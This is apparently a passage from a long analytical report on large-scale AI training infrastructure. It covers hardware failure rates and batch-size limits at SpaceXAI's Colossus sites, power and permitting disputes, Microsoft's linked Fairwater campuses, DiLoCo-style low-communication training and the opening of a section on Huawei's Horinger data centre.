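SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its prospectus, describes the company as the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". This implies the chips can work together on one model, but it doesn't show that SpaceXAI has ever used all of them that way. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers. Several problems make it difficult to do a single synchronous run across the whole site.

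The best public record of failures is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one every 3.1 hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes:

**3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours**

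On the 440,000 chips that Colossus 2 had in June 2026, a run would be interrupted every seven minutes. Despite its interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it can have lost at most about 18 minutes per interruption on average. At that rate, interruptions would waste about 60% of a run on 100,000 chips, and a run on 440,000 would make no progress. To keep losses below 10%, engineers would have to recover from each interruption within three minutes on 100,000 chips and within about 40 seconds on 440,000.

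Newer chips may fail more or less often than Meta's did. A company can also change how it recovers from failures, by keeping spare machines ready, saving copies of the model in other machines' memory instead of on slow disks, or letting the remaining groups of chips continue while one restarts. These methods make large runs possible, but they use chips, memory and engineers' time.

A slow machine also delays all the others. Suppose each server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running slowly in any step. About 1% of steps would then be slow with 100 servers, and about 71% with 12,500. Operators therefore have to find and replace machines that are only slightly slow, which is harder than finding broken ones.

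Even if every machine worked perfectly, there would be a limit on how many could usefully share the work. A batch is the set of examples that the chips process between one update of the weights and the next. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so the model needs fewer updates. But once the estimate is good, more examples barely improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*:

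**steps = S × (1 + B_crit / B)**

**examples = E × (1 + B / B_crit)**

B is the batch size, S the smallest possible number of steps and E the smallest possible number of examples. B_crit is the critical batch size, at which training takes 2S steps and 2E examples. Below it, adding chips works well. Doubling the batch from a tenth of the critical size to a fifth cuts the steps by 45% and needs only 9% more examples. Doubling it from the critical size cuts the steps by just 25% and needs 50% more examples, so a company would use twice the chips and pay for 50% more computation to finish in 25% less time.

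The critical batch size rises as the model improves, so larger runs can use larger batches. Meta increased Llama 3's batch from 4 million tokens to 16 million during training. At 16 million, each chip in the run had about 1,000 tokens' worth of work per step. If the same batch were spread over 440,000 chips, each would have about 36 tokens' worth.

When each chip has so little work, moving data takes up a larger share of the time. If engineers split a table of weights by both rows and columns across 100 times as many chips, each chip does a hundredth of the arithmetic but still exchanges about a tenth as much data. As engineers add more chips, the arithmetic units eventually spend most of their time waiting for data.

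Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that, in a three-month training run, the share of peak speed achieved would begin to fall significantly above about 10^28 FLOP. They expected developers to reach that size in about three years if growth continued. Epoch AI's summary of the same work put the threshold at 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

They also found a harder limit, caused by delay, at about 10^31 FLOP. A run that needs 50 million steps can finish in three months only if each step takes less than 0.16 seconds, and in that time signals must pass through every layer of the model and back. Adding chips can't shorten the delay between layers. Both limits would rise if developers found ways to use much larger batches, or models with fewer, wider layers.

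Colossus 2 is large enough for the lower limit to matter. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, the whole site in November 2026 could do about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, just short of the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic it would do half as much. A site several times larger would therefore gain less from devoting all its chips to one run, unless developers have improved on the methods of 2024. Such a site could still run many smaller jobs at full efficiency.

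### What the size bought

xAI, founded in 2023, used Colossus to train Grok 4 in the largest known training run in the world. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's model data. Grok 4 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly passed it a month later, though its training used an estimated 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much as Grok 4's.

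These are outside estimates, and OpenAI could build on years of work that xAI had not done. Still, the comparison suggests that compute helped xAI catch up but did not give it a lasting lead. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that a Pentagon official told a court in 2026 that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. This is some evidence that Grok remained competitive, but the Pentagon is a customer and the official's statement supported the company's side in a lawsuit.

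SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have used Colossus 2, its larger site, for a proportionately larger training run. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 1 with 200,000 chips would take about ten weeks to do all of Grok 4's training computation, and Colossus 2 as of November 2026 would take about ten days. But in *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's data that the largest known training run draws only a little over 100 megawatts, while Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts. SpaceXAI may have trained a much larger model in secret. It also has other uses for the chips, including renting them out.

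In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. It presented the deal as a way to serve its customers and doubled some usage limits the same day. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company had been rationing access. Musk said SpaceXAI could spare the site because it had already moved training to Colossus 2.

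Anthropic then expanded to Colossus 2. Together the two sites bring SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. In *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus, robonomics used the price and an assumed rate per chip to estimate that Anthropic was renting about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2, which would be about a fifth of the chips there in June 2026.

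The deal suggests that building a huge site may not force its owner to develop better models. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it needed income from its chips, and it earned some by serving a rival's customers. But the deal made faster progress easier for Anthropic, which got a finished site within a month instead of waiting years for a new one. Each chip Anthropic rents for customers can also free one of its own for research. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX also has to keep its sites attractive to tenants.

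### Power, permits and neighbours

How quickly SpaceXAI could build depended on its access to electricity. Mobile gas generators helped it open Colossus 1 in four months, while new sites in markets such as Virginia can wait more than five years for a grid connection, according to Cleanview, an energy-data firm. For Colossus 2, the company put its generators just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits.

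Gaffney reported that by July 2026 regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. Residents complained of constant noise. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in April, alleging that the company was running a power plant without a permit. In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security.

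Colossus 2 began drawing power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public utility, around the start of December 2026, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). Waiting for that connection would have delayed the site by about 13 months. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the IT power Colossus 2 had at each stage could have earned between $6 billion and $8 billion over those 13 months, if customers had paid for all of it.

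Companies are under direct pressure to open data centres sooner, because waiting for the grid means giving up billions. Those that bring their own turbines to avoid the wait face lawsuits and angry neighbours. Opening sooner speeds up AI development only to the extent that developers use the extra months for research and training.

Local governments can remove that choice, even for developers with their own generators, by imposing a moratorium on new data centres, such as those approved in November 2026. A moratorium usually leaves existing sites alone, so it would make sites like Colossus more valuable and push new construction elsewhere. Developers that cannot get enough land and power in one place can spread a training run over several smaller sites if the links between them are fast enough.

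## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and training across linked data centres

Fairwater is Microsoft's newest AI data centre design. The company has opened Fairwater campuses near Atlanta, Georgia, and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. A private fibre network connects them so that chips at both sites can work on the same model.

### Why developers join sites

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the work is spread over distant places because of the availability of land and power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains why several medium-sized sites are easier to supply with power than one huge one. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need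 less power than expected. They can replace a smaller customer more easily.

The grid has a lot of spare capacity outside peak hours. Epoch AI cites an estimate that new data centres could draw 76 gigawatts from existing capacity if they throttled their chips for 22 hours a year. The spare capacity is scattered, so a company would have to build in many places to use much of it.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* that the company has tried to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. That is equivalent to 3.2- to 4.6-fold growth a year. The record for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so at the faster end of that range Microsoft's training capacity would grow faster than the single-site record.

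### The two campuses

Lockwood describes a Fairwater site as having a building for GPUs, a separate one for storage and ordinary processors, and a large cooling plant. The GPU building has two storeys, so engineers can use shorter cables to connect racks to those above and below. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that each GPU building uses about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 GB200 chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts each rack of 72 chips at about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run about 2,100 racks, or 154,000 chips, which is close to the estimate.

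In Atlanta, Microsoft left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs because it considers the local grid reliable enough. This saved money and construction time. Synchronous training causes sudden swings in power use because all the chips start and stop calculating together. In large clusters, these swings can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft smooths them by giving idle chips extra work, capping the chips' power and storing energy on site.

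The table combines Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Date | Campus | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Atlanta | 388,000 | 321 MW | $12.2bn |
| Apr 2026 | Wisconsin | 446,000 | 369 MW | $14.0bn |
| June 2026 | Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24.1bn |
| Feb 2027 (projected) | Wisconsin | 889,000 | 737 MW | $27.9bn |
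| May 2028 (projected) | Wisconsin | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW | $85.7bn |

The projection for February 2027 may be too early, because Microsoft (2026) expects to complete its second Wisconsin facility in 2028. The final figure, which would make Wisconsin the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, depends on nine more buildings. Workers were still levelling the ground for those buildings in May 2026.

When the first Wisconsin facility became fully operational in June 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the state now had the world's most powerful supercomputer. Epoch AI's estimates do not support this, since Microsoft's Atlanta campus had 769,000 H100-equivalents by then and Wisconsin had 446,000. Together, the two linked Fairwater campuses have about 1.2 million, less than the 1.475 million that Epoch AI counted at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 campus in November.

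Microsoft says its Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and OpenAI use the network. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Wisconsin facility as fully dedicated to OpenAI, while Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of each campus.

### What Microsoft has announced and what developers have trained

Microsoft calls the network between its sites the AI WAN (wide area network). It uses dedicated fibre, some new and some bought years earlier, and Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles in one year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report a planned speed of over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10,000. Guthrie also described a faster "one petabit network" (1,000 terabits per second) between neighbouring Fairwater buildings in Atlanta.

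Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes large-scale training across regions as the purpose of the AI WAN. In November 2025, when Microsoft announced that Atlanta and Wisconsin formed an "AI superfactory", one of its managers described a network of sites supporting a single training job. But by Epoch AI's timeline, the Wisconsin campus had no working GPU building until April 2026. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more careful in the interview with Patel, where he said the goal was to combine the sites for a large training job and that Microsoft would also use them to generate data and run inference. None of these announcements names a model that the two campuses have trained together.

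The evidence from Google is firmer. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. According to Epoch AI, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across an estimated two to four buildings that were close together. In a test in May 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across sites therefore works, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has trained a leading model across a distance like the one between Atlanta and Wisconsin.

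### One training step across two sites

The simplest way to share a run between distant sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. A single step goes like this:

1. Software divides the batch of examples between the sites.
2. The chips at each site run their examples through the model and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs.
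3. The chips within each site average their gradients.
4. The sites send each other their averages.
5. Each site combines the two averages, giving more weight to the site that processed more examples. All the chips then make the same update, so the two copies of the model stay identical.

Only the fourth part of the step uses the long-distance link. If engineers split each layer of the model between the sites instead, data would have to cross the link in every layer.

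For a model with one trillion weights, and two bytes for each number in the gradient, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. The time this takes depends on the speed of the link and its length, since light in fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre:

**exchange time ≈ data / link speed + distance × 5 microseconds per km**

WhiteFiber, a company that rents out AI computing, sells a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart. The company advertises 136 terabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. The table compares this link with the AI WAN, using the straight-line distance between Atlanta and Wisconsin, which is shorter than the real cable route.

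| Link | Speed | Distance | Time to send 2 TB | Delay each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber | 136 Tb/s | 83 km | 118 ms | 0.4 ms |
| AI WAN, planned | 300 Tb/s | 1,130 km | 53 ms | 5.6 ms |
| AI WAN, after expansion | 10,000 Tb/s | 1,130 km | 1.6 ms | 5.6 ms |

On the first two links, transfer time depends far more on the amount of data than on the distance. Distance accounts for more of the time only when the link is extremely fast. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes to send the same gradient, which is why companies pay for their own fibre.

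The exchange slows training less when the chips calculate for longer between exchanges. An extra 0.12 seconds lengthens a 5-second step by 2.4% and a 1-second step by 12%. Engineers can hide some of this delay by starting the exchange before the calculation finishes. The chips calculate gradients from the last layer of the model back to the first, so the sites can exchange the last layer's gradient while the chips work on the earlier layers.

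WhiteFiber's figures come from companies that sell the system. The network supplier DriveNets calculates in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026) that light needs at least 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip, so 0.9 milliseconds is plausible. WhiteFiber's earlier test reached 111.2 terabits per second rather than 136, and at that speed the exchange would take 0.14 seconds. If either speed adds up traffic in both directions, the exchange would take twice as long. The tests measured the link, and keeping a large training run going over it for months is harder.

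### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI examined how a much larger training run could be spread across the eastern United States. It identified 23 gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. In its hypothetical design, a data centre would sit beside each plant, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. The data centres would together have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs, enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times the compute Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4.

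Epoch AI chose pretraining as the hardest case and considered a model with 72 trillion weights trained on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. It estimated that the chips could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens per step. The run would need about 1.8 million steps, and each could last 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites would have to exchange their gradients in less than a quarter of a second.

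The gradient for such a model is about 1,150 terabits. With 6,000 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, sending it takes 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The total is within the limit, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site.

The network would be cheap compared with the buildings and racks. Epoch AI estimated that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Real networks may cost more. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That would still be only about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for the buildings and racks.

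Epoch AI concluded that power shortages are unlikely to slow AI scaling much, because companies can split a training run across sites when they cannot get enough power in one place. It still expected companies to prefer single campuses where possible, because they would not need permits in many states and could use training methods that need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

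The result depends heavily on batch size. The figure of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from smaller experiments, while DeepSeek V3, one of the few large models with published details, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, so an exchange of 0.21 seconds would add almost 80% to the training time unless the sites did much of it while the chips were calculating.

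Epoch AI also assumed that engineers had already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site. That is a large assumption, because the run is well above the threshold of about 10^28 FLOP where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected data movement to start wasting much of the chips' time.

### Congestion, failures and unequal sites

Epoch AI's calculation allows for a few lost packets, but training traffic is hard for a long link to handle because all the chips send their results in a burst at the end of each step. If a switch at the far end starts to overflow, data keeps arriving while its signal to slow down travels back to the sender. On WhiteFiber's link, about 15 gigabytes can arrive during one round trip. Between Atlanta and Wisconsin at 300 terabits per second, the amount would be more than 400 gigabytes. The switches need enough memory to hold this excess, or they will drop packets.

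Longer networks also have more parts that can fail. RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take center stage at OFC* (2026) reports a talk by Kannan Raj, who designs AI infrastructure at Oracle. Raj said operators now deal with millions of links, some of which drop out and come back unpredictably. The method AI chips use to write directly into one another's memory handles such faults poorly.

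At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 3.7 million chips would be interrupted every 49 seconds, or about once every ten steps. A single campus of that size would have the same rate of chip failures, but a distributed run also depends on thousands of kilometres of cable and the equipment along it, which can fail too. Distribution could help with recovery, because if one of the 23 sites failed, the others could continue with a slightly smaller batch if the software supported it.

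Differences between sites also waste time. If Microsoft divided each batch equally between its two campuses, Atlanta, which has 1.7 times as much compute as Wisconsin, would finish early and wait for 42% of every step. Together, the sites would use only 73% of their combined computing power. Giving Atlanta 63% of the examples would solve this, but the right share changes whenever machines slow down or fail. Connecting older supercomputers, which Microsoft says the AI WAN allows, makes the work harder to balance.

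These problems don't rule out distributed training, but they make it harder to keep the chips busy, and engineers have to solve them again for each new combination of sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining, because a site can generate many attempts at a task without exchanging gradients at every step. Some of the benefit of linked sites may therefore come from work that puts little demand on the network between them.

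### When one site's power no longer sets the limit

Epoch AI earlier forecast that single campuses would reach between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for a training run of at most 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A distributed network could use between 2 and 45 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly seven times as much.

Training across linked data centres makes faster progress cheaper for companies that already own several large sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that a developer that cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place could divide a run into ten one-gigawatt blocks. Smaller sites also become more valuable, because a company can add them to a large run instead of reserving them for customers. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks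 across regions for clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

Training across several sites also weakens an unintended constraint on AI development. If a local government blocks a data centre or a utility refuses to supply it, the developer can put the chips elsewhere and still use them in the same training run. Regulators would find such a run harder to recognise. Satellite images can show the size of each campus but not whether two campuses are training the same model.

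So far, though, a shortage of power at one site does not seem to have limited any known training run. The largest known run draws only a little over 100 megawatts, and the Atlanta site alone has more than six times that much power. Microsoft's plans also suggest that it sees links as an addition to huge sites, not a replacement. If Wisconsin reaches its projected size in 2028, adding all of Atlanta's present compute would enlarge a run there by only 17%.

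Microsoft has been under more immediate pressure to build quickly. Its first Wisconsin facility took about two years to build after it was announced in May 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe slow progress there helped Oracle win OpenAI's Stargate contract, since Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had its first building running by September 2025. They report that Microsoft has since been looking for any capacity it can get quickly, including in remote places. The AI WAN makes such places more useful for training if Microsoft can connect them with enough fibre. Developers would not need most of that fibre if their sites had to exchange results only rarely.

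## Core Automation's training run between sites 9,000 miles apart

Core Automation is an AI laboratory whose main near-term product is the automation of its own research, according to Sacra's *Core Automation automating its research*. On 2 November 2026, it described a training run it had split between two sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometres) apart. The sites had different kinds of AI chips, and the link between them carried 25 gigabits per second, about a twelve-thousandth of the speed Microsoft plans for its own network. The model was a mixture of experts with about 32 billion weights.

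The company also compared its method with standard training at equal compute. The two losses on computer code were about 0.2525 and 0.2549 bits per byte. This gap of less than 1% could easily come from chance unless repeated runs show it too. Bits per byte measures the average information required, beyond the model's predictions, to specify each byte of a text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so either model could in principle compress code to about 3% of its size. In a separate test, Core Automation used eight learners, which are copies of a model that each train alone between exchanges.

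### Twenty seconds for every step

With standard data-parallel training, the sites would have to exchange 64 gigabytes (512 gigabits) of gradients at every step, which would take about 20 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. The distance would add only about 0.07 seconds. If the chips needed 5 seconds to calculate each step, they would be idle for four-fifths of the run.

To keep the exchange below 5% of the calculating time, Core Automation would need a link more than 100 times as fast. Synchronous training works well when the links are good enough. In NVIDIA's test across two sites, 3,072 GPUs kept over 96% of their single-site speed.

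A developer with a slow link can let each site update its own copy of the model many times before the sites exchange anything. It could also make each step longer by giving the chips more examples, but each step would have to last nearly seven minutes and use about 80 times as many examples, and most of the extra calculation beyond the critical batch size is wasted.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-documented method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. They adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on data that stays where it is. One round goes like this:

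1. Every learner starts with the same weights.
2. Each learner trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its net change over the whole round, and this is all it sends.
4. Software averages the net changes.
5. An "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the starting weights, and every learner begins the next round from the result.

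In symbols, with M learners:

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)**

**θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)**

Here θ_old is the weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is learner m's weights at the end. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The net changes, 0.10 and 0.04, average 0.07, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, a share of the changes from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, it ends up below 0.93. Douillard and colleagues found that this optimiser gave much better models than simple averaging.

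On Core Automation's link, a round of 100 five-second steps would take 500 seconds of calculation and 20 seconds of exchange, which adds 4% to the training time. The blog post *diloco streaming low communication distributed llm training* gives 500 steps as the usual length of a round in the original method, which would cut the overhead to less than 1%. But longer rounds let the learners drift further apart before each merger, and too much drift makes training unstable.

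*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) recounts the original result that DiLoCo could reach about the same final performance as data-parallel training with far less communication. But every learner still had to stop at the end of a round, send all its changes at once and wait for the slowest learner.

### Smaller exchanges and fewer bits

Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) spreads the exchange over the round by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments, each of Core Automation's would be about 2.7 gigabytes and take 0.85 seconds to send. If one fragment were sent during each five-second step, the link would be busy only 17% of the time.

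Streaming DiLoCo also rounds each number to 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the 0.85 seconds to about 0.2. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) tested how far this rounding can go by simulating training over long-distance fibre. On a model with only 22,000 weights, rounding to 5 bits raised the final loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. Losing the link for 2% of rounds had no clear effect.

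But some bits have to arrive intact. In the format that Reddy tested, each group of 32 values shares a scale, a number that sets how large all of them are. A language model with 70 million weights tolerated errors in 1% of the other bits, but its training collapsed when one in a million scale bits was wrong.

Reddy also found that short tests can miss serious damage. If each site applies a rounded update while the central copy of the model applies the exact one, the copies slowly diverge. With 4-bit updates, the penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. Applying the same rounded update to the central copy eliminated the penalty and added no overhead.

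### Training without waiting

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed the requirement that learners keep pace with one another. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready, merges their versions and sends back the result. The syncer leaves out learners that have broken down until they return.

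The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. It can proceed with a single learner, but if the network has time to spare, it waits briefly for others. A test with two generations of Google's TPUs, in which the slowest learners natively ran 18% behind the fastest, showed why the pause matters:

| Rule for merging | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
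| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with any one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with one after a short pause | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging as soon as one learner was ready kept all the chips busy but produced a much worse model. A short pause before merging recovered almost all the lost quality. This matters for a run like Core Automation's, where different chips would rarely finish at the same moment.

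Decoupling also reduces the time that very large runs lose to chip failures. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Data-parallel training spent 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled training with eight learners spent 88%, the same as a single learner with an eighth as many chips, because a failure interrupts only the learner in which it happens. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

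*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange in another way, by having learners mix their weights only approximately, so their copies stay close without becoming identical. This kept chips busier and made training more robust to communication failures, and the results were comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

### What happens to quality as runs grow

Leading developers would have little use for a method that worked only for small models. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared decoupled training across eight learners with standard training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and found similar scores at each size. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-weight model scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images with decoupled training, against 70.1 and 58.7 with standard training. The team concludes that DiLoCo performs better relative to standard training as models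 get larger.

Mixture-of-experts models, like Core Automation's, were a harder test because training has to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and each learner can only balance the tokens it sees. The team still found similar scores once the models were large enough. In one comparison, the text score was 67.9 with eight learners and 68.4 with standard training.

In 2025, however, Acker and colleagues found that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than data-parallel training. The Google results also look more mixed after the models had further training on specific skills. The decoupled model beat the standard one on a mathematics test, 35.4 to 23.8, but trailed it on a knowledge test, 18.6 to 21.4. A second decoupled model, trained through simulated failures, scored 28.7 in mathematics and 18.3 in knowledge. The mathematics scores vary too much to show an advantage, but both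 decoupled models scored lower than the standard one on knowledge, which could be a real loss.

Adding learners creates a separate problem, because changes to the weights in different directions partly cancel out when averaged. Two changes of equal size at right angles, for example, average to a change only 71% as large. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team therefore averages the size and direction of the changes separately, and found that this improved results as the number of learners grew. With this correction, a 2-billion-weight model lost no measurable quality when the number of learners rose from four to sixteen for parts of the run.

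The losses from DiLoCo thus seem to shrink with model size and to be manageable for up to about sixteen learners. Applying these findings to models with trillions of weights, or to hundreds of learners, means extrapolating from models at least a hundred times smaller.

### Training over the public internet

The table lists some of the largest models that developers have trained with DiLoCo or its relatives.

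| Model | Weights | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Google's test model, 2026 | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s between four US regions |
| Core Automation, 2026 | 32 billion | 25 Gb/s between two sites |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | public internet |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | emulated 1 Gb/s links |

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google's run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation. Covenant-72B is the most open of the four because its participants did not have to trust one another. DiLoCoX, the largest model, was only partially trained, on machines whose connections its developers had deliberately slowed, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). They measured a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary synchronisation on the same slow links.

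All of these runs are small by the standards of leading developers. A common approximation is that training takes six FLOP per token for each weight in use. A 72-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26. Even if Core Automation's model used all its weights for every token and trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/260 of Grok 4's total.

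Epoch AI found that training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year. If leading runs grow fivefold a year, internet training would take about five years to close a thousandfold gap with them. If leading runs stayed at the size of Grok 4, it would take a little over two. Epoch AI considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that developers will gather enough compute for it this decade, so the main obstacle is persuading enough people to contribute their chips.

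Large companies don't have that problem, since they already own chips in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their multi-site runs from community runs, which have no central point of control. That would make community runs harder for governments to regulate, but the companies' runs matter more for the pace of AI development in the next few years.

### Putting idle chips to work

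For those companies, DiLoCo makes faster progress cheaper by letting more chips work on one model. According to Douillard, Google can use it to turn "stranded resources into useful capacity". These resources include older chips, sites with only ordinary network connections and machines that customers leave idle at night.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this by training a 2-billion-weight model with four permanent learners and adding others from time to time, as if chips became available overnight. The extra chips were present for half of the computation, so they could at best halve the training time. With twelve extra learners, decoupled training took 38% less time and standard training took 20% less. With one extra learner, decoupled training took 10% less time, but standard training took 7% more because bringing in the new chips took more time than they saved.

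Owners therefore give up more training when they leave chips idle. This may matter more for older chips, because a company that can still train on them has less reason to retire them. But the effect is smaller than the number of idle chips suggests, because many of them could already serve customers, run separate experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning without DiLoCo.

The gain also comes only once. If DiLoCo let a company use twice as many chips for a training run, that would equal about five months of growth at the historical rate of fivefold a year, after which the company would need more chips again.

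Each learner also must hold a complete copy of the model. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with 32 billion weights needs about half a terabyte, which just fits in an eight-chip H100 server. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 25 such servers with fast links between them. This memory requirement rules out most home computers and makes very small sites less useful as models grow.

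DiLoCo can let a developer avoid waiting for new fibre, but the developer still has to wait for electricity. A site that is months from its grid connection adds nothing to a training run, however little data it would have to exchange. Where power is plentiful but the best chips are not, a developer has to get its computing power from a larger number of weaker chips.

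## Huawei's Horinger data centre and the use of many weaker chips

US export controls keep Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from legally using the most advanced chip factories or buying the best memory, so its chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips and using more electricity. Thousands of its chips run at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% as much computing power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

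### Estimating Horinger's compute from above

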